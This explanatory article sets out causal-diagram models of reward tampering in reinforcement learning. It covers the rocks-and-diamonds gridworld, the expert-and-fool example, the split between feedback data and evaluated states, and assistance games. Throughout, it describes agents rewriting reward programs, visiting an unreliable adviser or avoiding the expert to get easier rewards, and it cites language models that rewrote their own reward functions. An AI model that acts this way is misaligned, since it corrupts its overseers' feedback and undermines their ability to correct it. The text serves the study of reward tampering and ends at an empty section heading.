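# Causal models of reward tampering: data about the reward function and the states it evaluates

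## How a causal graph represents an agent and its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to maximize a numerical reward. Its designers choose the reward to express a task. A chess program receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss; a self-driving car receives a positive reward for reaching its destination and negative rewards for breaking traffic rules. But an agent can sometimes get a high reward without doing what its designers want. One way this happens is reward tampering, in which the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. Researchers can use causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects, to work out from an agent's design whether it has any reason to tamper. The question is most pressing for an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it, because it can influence the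 answers, ratings or demonstrations it learns from.

### The reward process

The simplest formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode.

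In this setting the reward function is a fixed piece of mathematics. In a real system, it is a computer program, a person's judgement or a mixture of both, and it needs inputs, such as a camera image, to assign a reward. The user may also update it if it rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider how a capable agent might tamper with any of these parts. The agent might hack the program that computes the reward, glue a picture in front of the camera, or stop the user from giving feedback.

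When the reward function can change, we have to distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one. The intended reward function, Θ*, expresses the task the user wants done, and the agent never sees it directly. The implemented reward function, Θ_t, is the one in use at time t. The agent receives the observed reward, R(S_t; Θ_t). The intended reward, R(S_t; Θ*), is what it would receive if the implemented reward function matched the intended one.

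A small example runs through much of this literature. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent moves about a board of square tiles and pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a marked goal area, so the reward at each step is

R_t = (diamonds in goal area) − (rocks in goal area).

As long as that formula is fixed, observed and intended reward coincide. To separate them, Everitt and Hutter replace the fixed signs with two parameters that sit on the board as tiles:

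R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on its tile. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. Both values start out wrong, so the implemented reward function initially favours rocks.

Suppose the board holds one diamond and two rocks. An agent that avoids the user and pushes both rocks into the goal area observes a reward of 2 per step, while the intended reward is −2. If it visits the user and then delivers only the diamond, the observed and intended rewards are both 1. A standard optimal agent maximises observed reward, so it sets both parameters to +1 and delivers all three objects, for an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1.

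### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also earn reward for the wrong behaviour without interfering with the reward process, by exploiting a badly specified reward function. This is called reward gaming. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers hope this will make it explore, but the robot soon finds that driving in circles is optimal, because the reward function was a poor description of exploring from the start.

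Reward tampering changes the process that determines an agent's reward. Some versions of the video game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter point out in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent could in principle use this bug to redefine the score. A tampering agent changes its objective so that the world already satisfies it, instead of changing the world to meet the objective as it ordinarily would.

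However, not every influence on the reward function is tampering. The agent that walks to the user tile also causes its reward function to change, as the user hopes. Whether an influence is improper depends on conditions that someone has to state, in this case that the agent neither walks around the user nor steps on the parameter tiles. It also depends on which part of the world is labeled "the reward function". A bare Markov decision process includes neither the conditions nor the label, so it is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered.

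The line between tampering and gaming is also less sharp than the two examples suggest. An agent that covers its camera with a picture of diamonds gives the reward function a false input without changing the function itself. Everitt and Hutter class this as tampering, though they grant that it is a special kind of gaming. Recent usage is even looser. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for both flawed reward signals and under-constrained environments, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy because rewards and environment together specify the task.

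Everitt, Kumar and Hutter judged that agents at the time were not capable of reward tampering in most environments. That judgement is now out of date. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks then rewrote their own reward functions, though in fewer than one per cent of cases in environments held out from training.

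### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows between the nodes that never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines the arrows by what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable, which affects the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. In the paper's example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm can prompt a call from the security company. Setting off the alarm by hand may cause the call, but it won't cause a burglar to appear. Correlation has no such direction. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the difference with smoke. Seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but producing smoke with a smoke machine need not.

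The graph records only which variables directly affect which. A full causal model also includes, for each node X, a probability distribution P(x | parents of X), where the parents are the nodes with arrows into X. Multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any combination of values. Many different models can share the same graph, which limits what one can conclude from the graph alone.

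A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of nodes. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, which are always real-valued, represent what the agent maximises, which in reinforcement learning is the reward at each step. All other nodes are chance nodes. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make good decisions. AI safety researchers use them to predict what a system will have reason to do once it is trained to maximise a given objective.

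An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node is an information link, which specifies the information available to the agent when it acts. The agent's policy can depend only on this information. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, but the program can observe only a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has causal arrows from physical activity to step count and to fitness, another from the recommendation to fitness, and an information link from step count to the recommendation.

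The rocks-and-diamonds world goes into the same form. Each state S_t and action A_t has an arrow to the next state S_{t+1}, each state has an arrow to its reward R_t, and an information link runs from S_t to A_t. Adding the changeable parameters means adding a node Θ_t for each step, with an arrow to R_t, and an arrow from A_t to Θ_{t+1}, because the agent's steps can flip the parameters. Two kinds of route now lead from the first action to later reward:

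- A_1 → S_2 → R_2, on which the agent moves diamonds or rocks;
- A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2, on which it changes what counts as rewarding.

The user wants the agent to get reward by influencing the state, but an agent that maximises observed reward has no preference for that causal path over others.

A diagram can also represent an agent that does not know which reward function is correct. The unknown function becomes a chance node with arrows to the rewards and no information link to any action. The best action then depends on the whole history so far, because earlier events provide evidence about the hidden node. Everitt and Hutter mostly use one diagram to describe both the world and the agent's beliefs about it. This assumes that the agent understands the world's causal structure, which they expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to learn, but not that it knows the value of every node.

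### Reading an agent's reasons off the diagram

An instrumental goal is an effect that the agent can cause and has reason to cause because it raises the agent's reward. Influencing a variable X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward, because the agent must be able to affect X and X must be able to affect the reward.

An agent can plan to influence a variable only if doing so is useful to it and within its power. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but may be unable to cause it. Another example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online, considering the effect on students' test results. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so attendance lies on a path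 from the decision to the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but no arrow leads to it from the decision, so the lecturer cannot plan to change the results by making students ill or well.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the rule for diagrams with a single decision. In the paper's terms, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if its decision affects its utility through X. To state this formally, let U be the agent's total utility, and let X_d be the value X would have taken had the agent chosen d. Let U(X_d) be the utility if X took the value X_d while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from that of U for some alternative d.

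This requires a path because the two expectations are equal without one. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X_d is X, and the substitution changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, then U is the same whatever value X takes. The restriction to one decision is less limiting than it sounds, because one can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision or fix the agent's later policies in advance.

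The rule also suggests how to redesign a system. Suppose a program selects posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so changing the user's opinions can be an instrumental goal. For example, a more emotional user may be easier to predict. One proposed redesign rewards the program for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts. This removes the arrow from the user's changed opinions to the reward, so the program no longer has a reason to change them. The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, without including the effect of earlier posts. Everitt and Hutter treat reward tampering the same way throughout, representing each problem as a path in a diagram and each solution as a design change that removes the path.

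If every directed path from X to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence X is to make it more informative. An information link into an action gives the agent information without restricting which action it can choose. The agent could have taken any of the same actions without altering X, so altering X can increase its reward only if the new value helps it choose better.

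The fitness program shows the difference. More physical activity improves fitness directly, so the program would benefit from being able to increase it. The tracker's firmware affects fitness only through the step count and the program's own recommendation. The program would therefore benefit from firmware that counts more accurately, but firmware rigged to report extra steps would only mislead it. An estimate of walking distance computed purely from the step count adds nothing if the program already sees the count, so one can delete the link from the estimate to the recommendation before reading the diagram.

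The exemption covers only effects that pass through the agent's own actions. If X affects the reward through what the user does next, the agent may have reason to control X. An agent that learns its reward function therefore has no reason to falsify the user's answers if they affect the reward only through the agent's own later choices.

### Why a missing path proves more than a path

Both rules are better at ruling out incentives than at establishing them. A missing path rules out the incentive in every model that fits the graph, whatever the probabilities. The presence of a path shows only that *some* model with that graph contains the incentive, and the actual system may not. Everitt and Hutter mention a reward function that already gives the maximum reward to every state. The path through Θ_2 is still there, but the agent gains nothing by using it. The graph also doesn't show how strong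 an incentive is. One could draw the same diagram even if the parameter tiles were so far away that the episode ended before the agent could reach them.

This asymmetry suits a designer who wants to be sure that a motive is absent, but the assurance depends on the diagram being accurate. For example, a designer who drew the Super Mario game from its rule book would leave out the arrow from the controller to the code that keeps the score. Everitt, Carey and colleagues concede that the causal structure must be known beforehand, but add that this is partly manageable because much of the structure follows from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective.

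An agent with no instrumental goal to influence X may still affect it. An optimal policy may change X as a by-product of something else, even where X has no influence on reward. The analysis also covers only what an optimal agent has reason to do, whereas the behaviour of real agents also depends on their training algorithm, their training data and chance. Levine notes that an agent trained with a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, particularly when it meets situations unlike those of its training. Incentives are therefore best read as a guide to what increasingly capable reward maximisers would tend towards, which is how Everitt and Hutter use them.

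### Origins

Ring and Orseau described a form of reward tampering in 2011, before causal diagrams were used to study the problem. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. Of the four idealised agents they compared, only the one that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because the box hides the world it is trying to learn about. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, used causal graphs to classify the ways an agent's goals can depart from its designer's, according to whether the reward function is programmed in advance, supplied by a human or learned through interaction. Their 2019 paper replaced that report and used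 causal influence diagrams instead. A revision with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese* as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*. The 2019 version had a separate chapter on feedback tampering, but the revision distinguishes only tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, and treats the user's feedback as data for a learning process. It took the term "uninfluenceable", meaning a learning process that the agent cannot steer, from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Armstrong and colleagues had studied the same problem with a different formalism, in which the agent receives a single stream of observations that is not divided into data about its reward function and states that the reward function evaluates.

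## Data that inform the reward function and states that it evaluates

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it receives two sorts of information. An answer, a rating or a demonstration is evidence about what the user wants. The position of a diamond is a fact about the world, and how much reward it is worth depends on what the user wants. Everitt and Hutter give the two sorts separate variables, the data D_t and the state S_t, and separate places in the calculation of reward:

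R_t = R(S_t; RM(D_1, …, D_t)).

The reward model, RM, takes all the data received so far and returns a parameter Θ_t, which fixes the implemented reward function. That function takes the current state and returns a number. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the reward model would turn a user's request for diamonds into the two parameters, which the reward function would use to score the goal area. The request affects the score only through these parameters, which don't depend on the contents of the goal area.

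Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, write both steps as one function, R_t = M(S_t | D_1, …, D_{t−1}), and call the whole function the "reward model". Their data stop one step earlier, at D_{t−1}, so feedback on a state can change only later rewards.

The formula alone rules out very little, because any calculation from data and states fits it if the reward model returns a copy of the data as its "parameter". The causal graph makes the separation between data and states meaningful by specifying what affects the data, what affects the states, and which can affect the other.

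### The graph, arrow by arrow

Everitt and Hutter work through a small example in which every arrow has an explicit probability. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. At each step the agent can ask an expert for feedback, ask a fool, collect a rock or try to collect a diamond. Collecting a rock always works, while trying to collect a diamond succeeds one time in four. The state records whom the agent just asked or what it just collected. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the object it collects matches the most recent answer, and 0 otherwise.

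The arrow Θ* → D represents the influence of the user's wishes on the data. In the example, the expert always names the object that the user really wants. Without this arrow, the data would contain no information about the task. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add that Θ* must stay in the graph, even though the agent never sees it, because it is a common cause of all the feedback. Without it, the graph could not explain why separate pieces of feedback tend to agree.

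The arrow S → D represents the state's influence on the data. The agent hears the truth when it is with the expert, "rock" when it is with the fool, whatever the user wants, and nothing while it is collecting objects. In this example, the agent's actions affect the data only by changing the state. A 2021 revision of the paper also lets the data depend directly on the latest action. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues let the data depend on everything the agent has done so far, because people often give feedback on a whole stretch of behaviour.

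The arrow from D to the implemented reward function stands for the reward model. Its simple rule here is that the latest answer replaces all earlier ones. The last two arrows go from the state and the implemented reward function to the reward.

Θ*, which represents the user's wishes, has no direct arrow to the observed reward and affects it only through the data. An agent with misleading data can therefore earn a high reward for something the user does not want.

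The relation between data and states is lopsided. States may affect data, but the graph has no arrow from data to states, an absence that the 2021 revision turns into an explicit assumption. A designer can't simply delete the arrow S → D, because a user who comments on the agent's work has to be responding to that work. Yet this same arrow exposes the data to tampering. On the path

A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_3 → R_3,

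the agent goes to the fool, the fool's answer changes the reward function, and the new reward function pays for a rock that the agent collects at the next step.

The missing arrow D → S means that the user's answer does not directly change the state, such as the positions of the rocks. If a bystander overheard the user say "diamonds" and went to fetch one, the graph would need that arrow, and the agent might want the answer because it brings the bystander's help, regardless of what it teaches the agent about its goal. The separation still holds if the answer affects the state only through the agent's own choices. For example, an agent that hears "diamonds" and goes looking for them changes the state, which is the purpose of the feedback.

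The arrow S → D also means that the state can help us interpret the data. We learn nothing about what the user wants from knowing only that the agent is standing beside the fool. But if we also know that the answer was "rock", it matters who gave it, because the expert's answer would settle the question and the fool's is worthless. In general, two independent causes of the same effect become relevant to each other once the effect is known. The rule that the latest answer wins makes no use of this, because the reward model takes only the data as input and the answer doesn't come with the speaker's name. A learner that knows how each speaker behaves can use the state to interpret the answer.

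### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the user wants diamonds. The agent starts with the expert, who says so, then asks the fool and finally collects a rock. At that point four different things are true:

| Quantity | Its value in the example | Does the agent observe it? | Can the agent affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward function, Θ* | The user wants diamonds | No | No |
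| Data, latest answer | "Rock" | Yes | Yes, by choosing whom to ask |
| Implemented reward function, Θ_t | Collecting a rock earns 1 | It can be worked out from the data | Yes, through the data |
| State, S_t | The agent has just collected a rock | Yes | Yes, by acting |

The observed reward is 1, but the intended reward is 0. The agent did collect a rock, so the reward function evaluated an accurate state, and the error came from the data that inform the reward function.

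The data are distinct from the intended reward function, even where the expert is the only source of data and the answers always match that function. An intervention that gags the expert removes the data, but the user still wants diamonds just as much. The data are also distinct from the implemented reward function. An agent that hacks the program computing its reward changes Θ_t but leaves every recorded answer intact. An agent that obtains a false answer can change Θ_t even when the program works exactly as its designers intended.

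"State" is the most confusing term. In a bare Markov decision process, the state includes everything that affects what happens next, so it would have to include a changeable reward parameter. Everitt and Hutter therefore call S_t the "proper state" and use a different symbol for the pair of proper state and reward parameter. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues treat this as a choice about the level of detail. A diagram can show the pair as one node or two, and both versions may be accurate, but only the two-node version can show tampering with the parameter.

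### Two meanings of "observation"

Armstrong and colleagues describe the agent's life as a history, a sequence of actions and observations a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 … a_n o_n, where each observation is everything the agent receives at that step. The learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions given the complete history, and each reward function assigns a number to a complete history. The same observation can therefore both help determine the reward function and be part of what that function scores. Their formalism doesn't separate these two roles, so comparing it with Everitt and Hutter's requires splitting each observation into a data part and a state part.

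Everitt and Hutter use observations, which are partial views of the state, to model settings in which the agent cannot see the whole world. They write an observation as O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O), where Θ^O describes how the view relates to the world. In one of their gridworlds, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. These observations belong on the state side of the division, and they can also serve as the reward input when the reward function has no direct access to the state.

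The same event can be an observation in one paper but not in the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' running example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer is an observation. In Everitt and Hutter's vocabulary, the answer is data, and "observation" would apply to what the child sees of the world, such as a bank's job advertisements.

### A test for which role an item plays

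Data and states both affect the reward, so changing an item and watching the reward doesn't reveal the item's role. One has to check separately whether the item informs the reward function and whether the reward function evaluates it.

To check for the data role, pick some state s and keep it fixed while changing the item from x to x′. The item acts as data if, for at least one choice of s,

R(s; RM(…, x)) ≠ R(s; RM(…, x′)).

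To check for the state role, keep the reward function θ fixed and compare two states, s_x and s_x′, that differ only in the item. The item acts as part of the state if, for at least one θ that the agent might learn,

R(s_x; θ) ≠ R(s_x′; θ).

The state held fixed in the first comparison can be imaginary, such as next week's goal area with one diamond in it. This matters when the item is part of the world, because changing it would also change the present state.

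The simple cases give the expected results. Changing the expert's answer from "rock" to "diamond" changes the value of a collected rock, so the answer acts as data. With the reward function fixed, the answer itself has no value, so it isn't part of what the function evaluates. A collected diamond has value under the fixed function but doesn't act as data. The parent's advice in Armstrong and colleagues' example also acts only as data. It determines which reward function the child adopts, but the banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1 whatever the parent said. Their formalism allows something to be both data and part of what the function evaluates, but nothing in this example has both roles.

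Whether an item counts as data depends on how a given system uses it. The speaker's identity serves as data for an agent that knows fools are unreliable, but not for one that always adopts the latest answer.

### A smile and an approval button

Suppose a household robot brings its user coffee, and she smiles. If the robot treats the smile as evidence that she likes coffee, it will assign a higher reward to a future state in which she has coffee, whether or not she smiles in that state. The smile then acts as data, because it changes the reward the robot assigns to a given state. If the robot's reward function instead counts smiles, the smile is part of the state being evaluated. It adds to the current reward but does not change the reward for a state in which she has coffee and doesn't smile.

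A third possibility is that the reward function concerns the user's contentment, which the robot cannot see, and the robot treats the smile as a sign of it. The smile is then evidence about the state. If we hold the user's contentment and the reward function fixed, adding or removing a smile does not change the reward. The smile is an observation in Everitt and Hutter's sense rather than data, because an item counts as data only if it is evidence about the reward function.

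A robot can easily use the same smile in more than one of these ways. This makes smiles awkward for any learning process that is supposed to be uninfluenceable, because the robot is also supposed to please the user.

The same press of an approval button can be either data about the reward function or part of the state it evaluates, depending on how the designer uses it. If each press gives the robot a reward of 1, the reward function is a fixed rule that counts presses. A press is then a feature of the state, and the robot has a strong incentive to bring it about. Alternatively, the designer can store each press as a rating of the behaviour that came before it and train a reward model on the ratings. A press then gives no reward itself, but it changes how the robot will value similar behaviour in future.

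Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason to prefer the second design. They call it naive to feed a person's rewards and punishments straight into a reinforcement learner, because people in experiments reward a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. Someone might approve of a clumsy robot that nearly delivers the coffee and withhold approval from a skilled one that spills a little. A system that counts presses would score the clumsy robot higher. A reward model interprets the presses, so it can in principle allow for the user's expectations.

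### A tidy room

The data considered so far come from people acting while the agent is present. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, extract data from the state itself. In their example, a robot's user, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice has been living in the room, and if she were indifferent to vases, she would probably have walked through this one and broken it by now. Because the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that she cares about it.

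Their algorithm works backwards from the room as the robot first finds it, s_0. For each possible reward parameter θ, it computes the probability that a person with those preferences, acting for some time before the robot arrived, would have left the room in this condition:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum runs over every past course of events τ that ends in s_0. It assumes that Alice usually chose good actions by her own lights but sometimes made mistakes. It then picks the θ that makes s_0 most probable, and uses it to evaluate states by r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s), a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases.

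The vase both informs the reward function and is part of the state it evaluates. Finding it broken would have led the robot to a different θ, and so to different values for other rooms. With θ fixed, a room with an intact vase scores higher than one with a broken vase. Because Alice's wishes shaped the room, the causal graph needs an arrow from the user's preferences to the state, which Everitt and Hutter's graph lacks. The 2021 revision of their paper notes that Shah and colleagues use this flow of information.

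The double use of s_0 affected the experiments. The algorithm assumes that Alice was steering towards s_0, so the reward function it infers probably gives s_0 as much reward as any other state. A robot that starts in s_0 and follows only that reward function has little reason to do anything. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to a separately specified one, such as a reward for reaching the purple door, and tested whether the combination did better than the specified reward alone.

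The robot usually inferred Alice's preferences correctly from the state of its environment. In one environment, it walked around the vase. In another, the specified reward was zero everywhere, but the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples collected, and it went on harvesting them. In a third, the room contained a running toy train and one battery fewer than before. The robot correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain the missing one. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its survival was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it.

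The algorithm also needs a model of how the environment behaves without human interference, to distinguish what Alice arranged from what would have happened anyway. Shah and colleagues specified this model and the list of features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned models. In a physics simulator, the resulting agent reproduced a specific skill when given a single state sampled from an expert performance of it.

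In these experiments, the dual role does not let the robot tamper, because the data are the state of the room when the robot arrives, and nothing it does later can change how the room looked then. Later states are only evaluated. If the robot kept updating on the room without accounting for its own actions, it would treat a vase it had broken as evidence that Alice does not care about vases.

### Human actions in an assistance game

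In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced this version. At each step, the human's action helps determine the next state and directly affects the reward. The robot also sees the action and can use it as evidence about the human's goal.

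In their example, the human makes office supplies first, and then the robot does. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely. The human can make two items in total, while the robot can make 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between.

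If the robot sees two staples, its average estimate of θ is 1/6, and it values a batch of 90 staples at 75. If it sees two paperclips, its estimate is 5/6, and it values the same batch at 15. The human's action therefore acts as data about the reward function, because it changes the value of a fixed outcome. The reward function also evaluates the action's result. With θ fixed at 1/6, the two staples are worth about 1.67, while two paperclips would be worth about 0.33.

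The two roles can conflict. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who thinks only of her own turn makes two staples. The robot then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that interprets her choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that her best policy is to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. At the lower limit, her loss on her own turn, 1 − 2θ, equals her gain on the robot's turn, 90θ − 40.

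Another difference is that what an action reveals depends on the human's policy, while its effect on the world does not. If she makes two staples, the outcome is the same under any policy, but the average estimate of θ is 1/6 if she follows the three-way rule above. If she simply maximises the value of her own turn, two staples show only that θ is below 1/2, and the average estimate is 1/4. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds this difference into its definitions. The next state depends on the actions the two players take, while the change in the robot's beliefs depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done with other goals.

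Everitt, Kumar and colleagues observe that assistance games look much like reward modelling if one treats the human's actions as the data D_t. In the causal diagram of an assistance game, however, the human's action affects the next state, which data are not supposed to do, and the reward depends on the human's preferences directly, not through the data.

Splitting the action into two nodes, one for the physical act and one for the robot's record of it, restores part of the separation. The act has arrows to both the next state and the record. Falsifying the record would mislead the robot without adding or removing a staple, so the record has no direct effect on the state and qualifies as data. But the state can still reveal the human's preferences. A robot that missed the act could learn about them by counting the staples on the table, just as Shah and colleagues' robot learns from the vase.

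In some models, the same variable both informs the assistant about the reward function and is evaluated by it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines the reward as r(a_H, a_A; θ), a function of the human's action, the assistant's action and the human's preference, with no separate state. The assistant sees only the human's action before choosing its own, and the reward function also evaluates that action.

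### Where the division comes from

The designer can choose only some of the arrows in a causal diagram. The reward model and the reward function are usually programs, so the designer chooses what each of them reads. This determines whether a button press counts as a reward or a rating, and it can make the robot learn from the room only once, on arrival. The other arrows describe the user and the surroundings, so the designer has to discover them. Labelling a variable "data" does not settle whether the user's answers reflect her wishes, whether the agent's behaviour affects those answers, or whether the answers affect anything else in the world.

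The division between data and states comes closest to existing without a designer's help when people give feedback through a channel that does nothing else. If someone compares pairs of video clips on a website, and a click only adds an entry to a training file, the click informs the reward model and nobody values it for its own sake. In Alice's room, time provides a natural division, because the robot cannot affect anything that happened before it arrived. The human's action in an assistance game has no such division, because making two staples both produces staples and reveals a preference for them. A designer who wants separate variables there has to introduce them.

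*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) explicitly divides the state of the world into an input terminal, through which people can revise the agent's goal, and everything else. It requires the terminal to have no direct effect on the rest of the world at the next step, so its diagram omits the arrow for that effect. A real terminal draws power, gives off heat and has a screen that passers-by can read, so the requirement can hold only approximately. The paper also acknowledges that its diagram fits two agents equally well, one with its proposed safety mechanism and one without.

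## Why an agent may gain by manipulating the data

An agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it can sometimes earn more by influencing the data than by doing the task. The argument for this has four premises:

- The agent chooses its actions to maximise the sum of its observed rewards.
- The data fix the implemented reward function.
- The agent's actions affect the data.
- Some of the reward functions that the data could produce are easier to satisfy than others.

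If all four hold, the agent can choose among reward functions as well as among ways of satisfying the one it has. Suppose the present data lead to a reward function θ, and the agent could spend a step or two obtaining data that lead to θ′ instead. It gains by doing so if it can get more reward under θ′ in the remaining time than under θ in the whole period. This comparison doesn't depend on what the user wants, because the intended reward function affects the observed reward only through the data. *Comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms*, a forum post that translates between the two formalisms, describes the agent as having a fixed process for estimating the reward function from the data. The agent applies this process even when the data are misleading.

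Each premise can hold in a system that is working as intended. Reinforcement learners are designed to maximise reward, and a reward function can be learned only if it depends on the data. The agent's actions affect the data because people have to see some behaviour, or hear a question, before they can respond to it. Armstrong and colleagues trace the problem to timing. Designers usually have a system learn its reward function and optimise it in separate stages. When the system does both at once, the user's feedback becomes a target for optimisation.

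The agent doesn't need to understand any of this either. Everitt and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning algorithms have an incentive to tamper with the reward function, including model-free algorithms, which learn what actions lead to reward without predicting how the world will respond. If going to an unreliable adviser is regularly followed by more reward, such an agent can learn to go there by trial and error.

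### Three routes from action to reward

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an action can raise later reward along three kinds of path:

| Path | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A_1 → S_2 → R_2 | Finds a diamond, which the reward function counts |
| A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_3 → R_3 | Goes to the fool, whose answer changes what counts |
| A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2 | Rewrites the program that computes the reward |

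The user wants the agent to earn its reward by finding diamonds. A designer might isolate or encrypt the reward program to stop the agent from tampering with it directly. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most such defences. But even a perfect defence would leave the agent able to manipulate the data, because the program has to accept answers from outside.

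The path through the data also starts with the same arrow as the intended path, from the action to the state. Removing that arrow would leave the agent unable to do its task. An agent that asks the expert an honest question uses the same sequence of arrows as one that visits the fool, so we can't tell from the path alone whether anything improper has happened.

### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the argument with a numerical example, the expert and the fool. An episode has three states and two actions. The agent starts with the expert, and the user wants diamonds, so the first answer is "diamond". As before, an attempt to get rocks always succeeds, an attempt to get a diamond succeeds one time in four, and the object named in the latest answer gives a reward of 1.

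One plan is to try for a diamond twice. The first reward, R_1, is 0 because the agent hasn't collected anything yet. Nobody gives feedback while the agent is collecting, so the expert's "diamond" remains the latest answer. Each attempt is worth 0.25 on average, so the plan is worth 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Another plan is to ask the fool and then collect a rock. R_1 is again 0. The agent's first action is to visit the fool, who says "rock", and R_2 is 0 because the agent hasn't collected an object yet. The second action is certain to produce a rock, which matches the latest answer, so R_3 is 1 and the plan is worth 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. A standard agent therefore prefers to ask the fool. The other agent designs that Everitt and Hutter consider can assign this plan a value of 0 and pursue diamonds instead.

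The same rules give the values of two further plans, which show where the gain comes from:

| First action | Second action | Observed reward, on average | Intended reward, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try for a diamond | Try for a diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask the fool | Collect a rock | 1 | 0 |
| Collect a rock | Collect a rock | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the fool | Try for a diamond | 0 | 0.25 |

Rocks earn the agent no reward while the expert's answer is in effect. Visiting the fool takes one step, and the fool's answer earns nothing by itself, but it makes every later rock earn reward.

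The motive therefore grows with the length of the episode. With n actions, looking for diamonds throughout is worth n/4, while asking the fool first and then collecting rocks is worth n − 1. With one action, looking for a diamond is better, at 0.25 against 0, but with ten, asking the fool is better, at 9 against 2.5. In a longer episode, a smaller difference in difficulty is also enough to make the visit worthwhile. With two actions, the fool is worth visiting only if an attempt at a diamond succeeds less than half the time, but with ten, any success rate below 90 per cent is enough.

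If the user had wanted rocks, the expert would have said so, and the agent would have collected two of them. Its observed and intended rewards would both have been 2, and visiting the fool would only have wasted a step. So this agent behaves as intended when the user wants what is easy to get, and a designer who tested it only on such tasks would see nothing wrong.

Suppose instead that the agent starts with the fool and has already heard "rock". It can earn 2 by collecting two rocks. If it uses its first action to visit the expert, it can then earn at most 1 when the expert also says "rock", and 0.25 on average when the expert says "diamond". The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the expert, whatever the user wants. An agent can manipulate its data by not asking a question, which is harder to notice than a visit to the fool.

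### Where the argument fails

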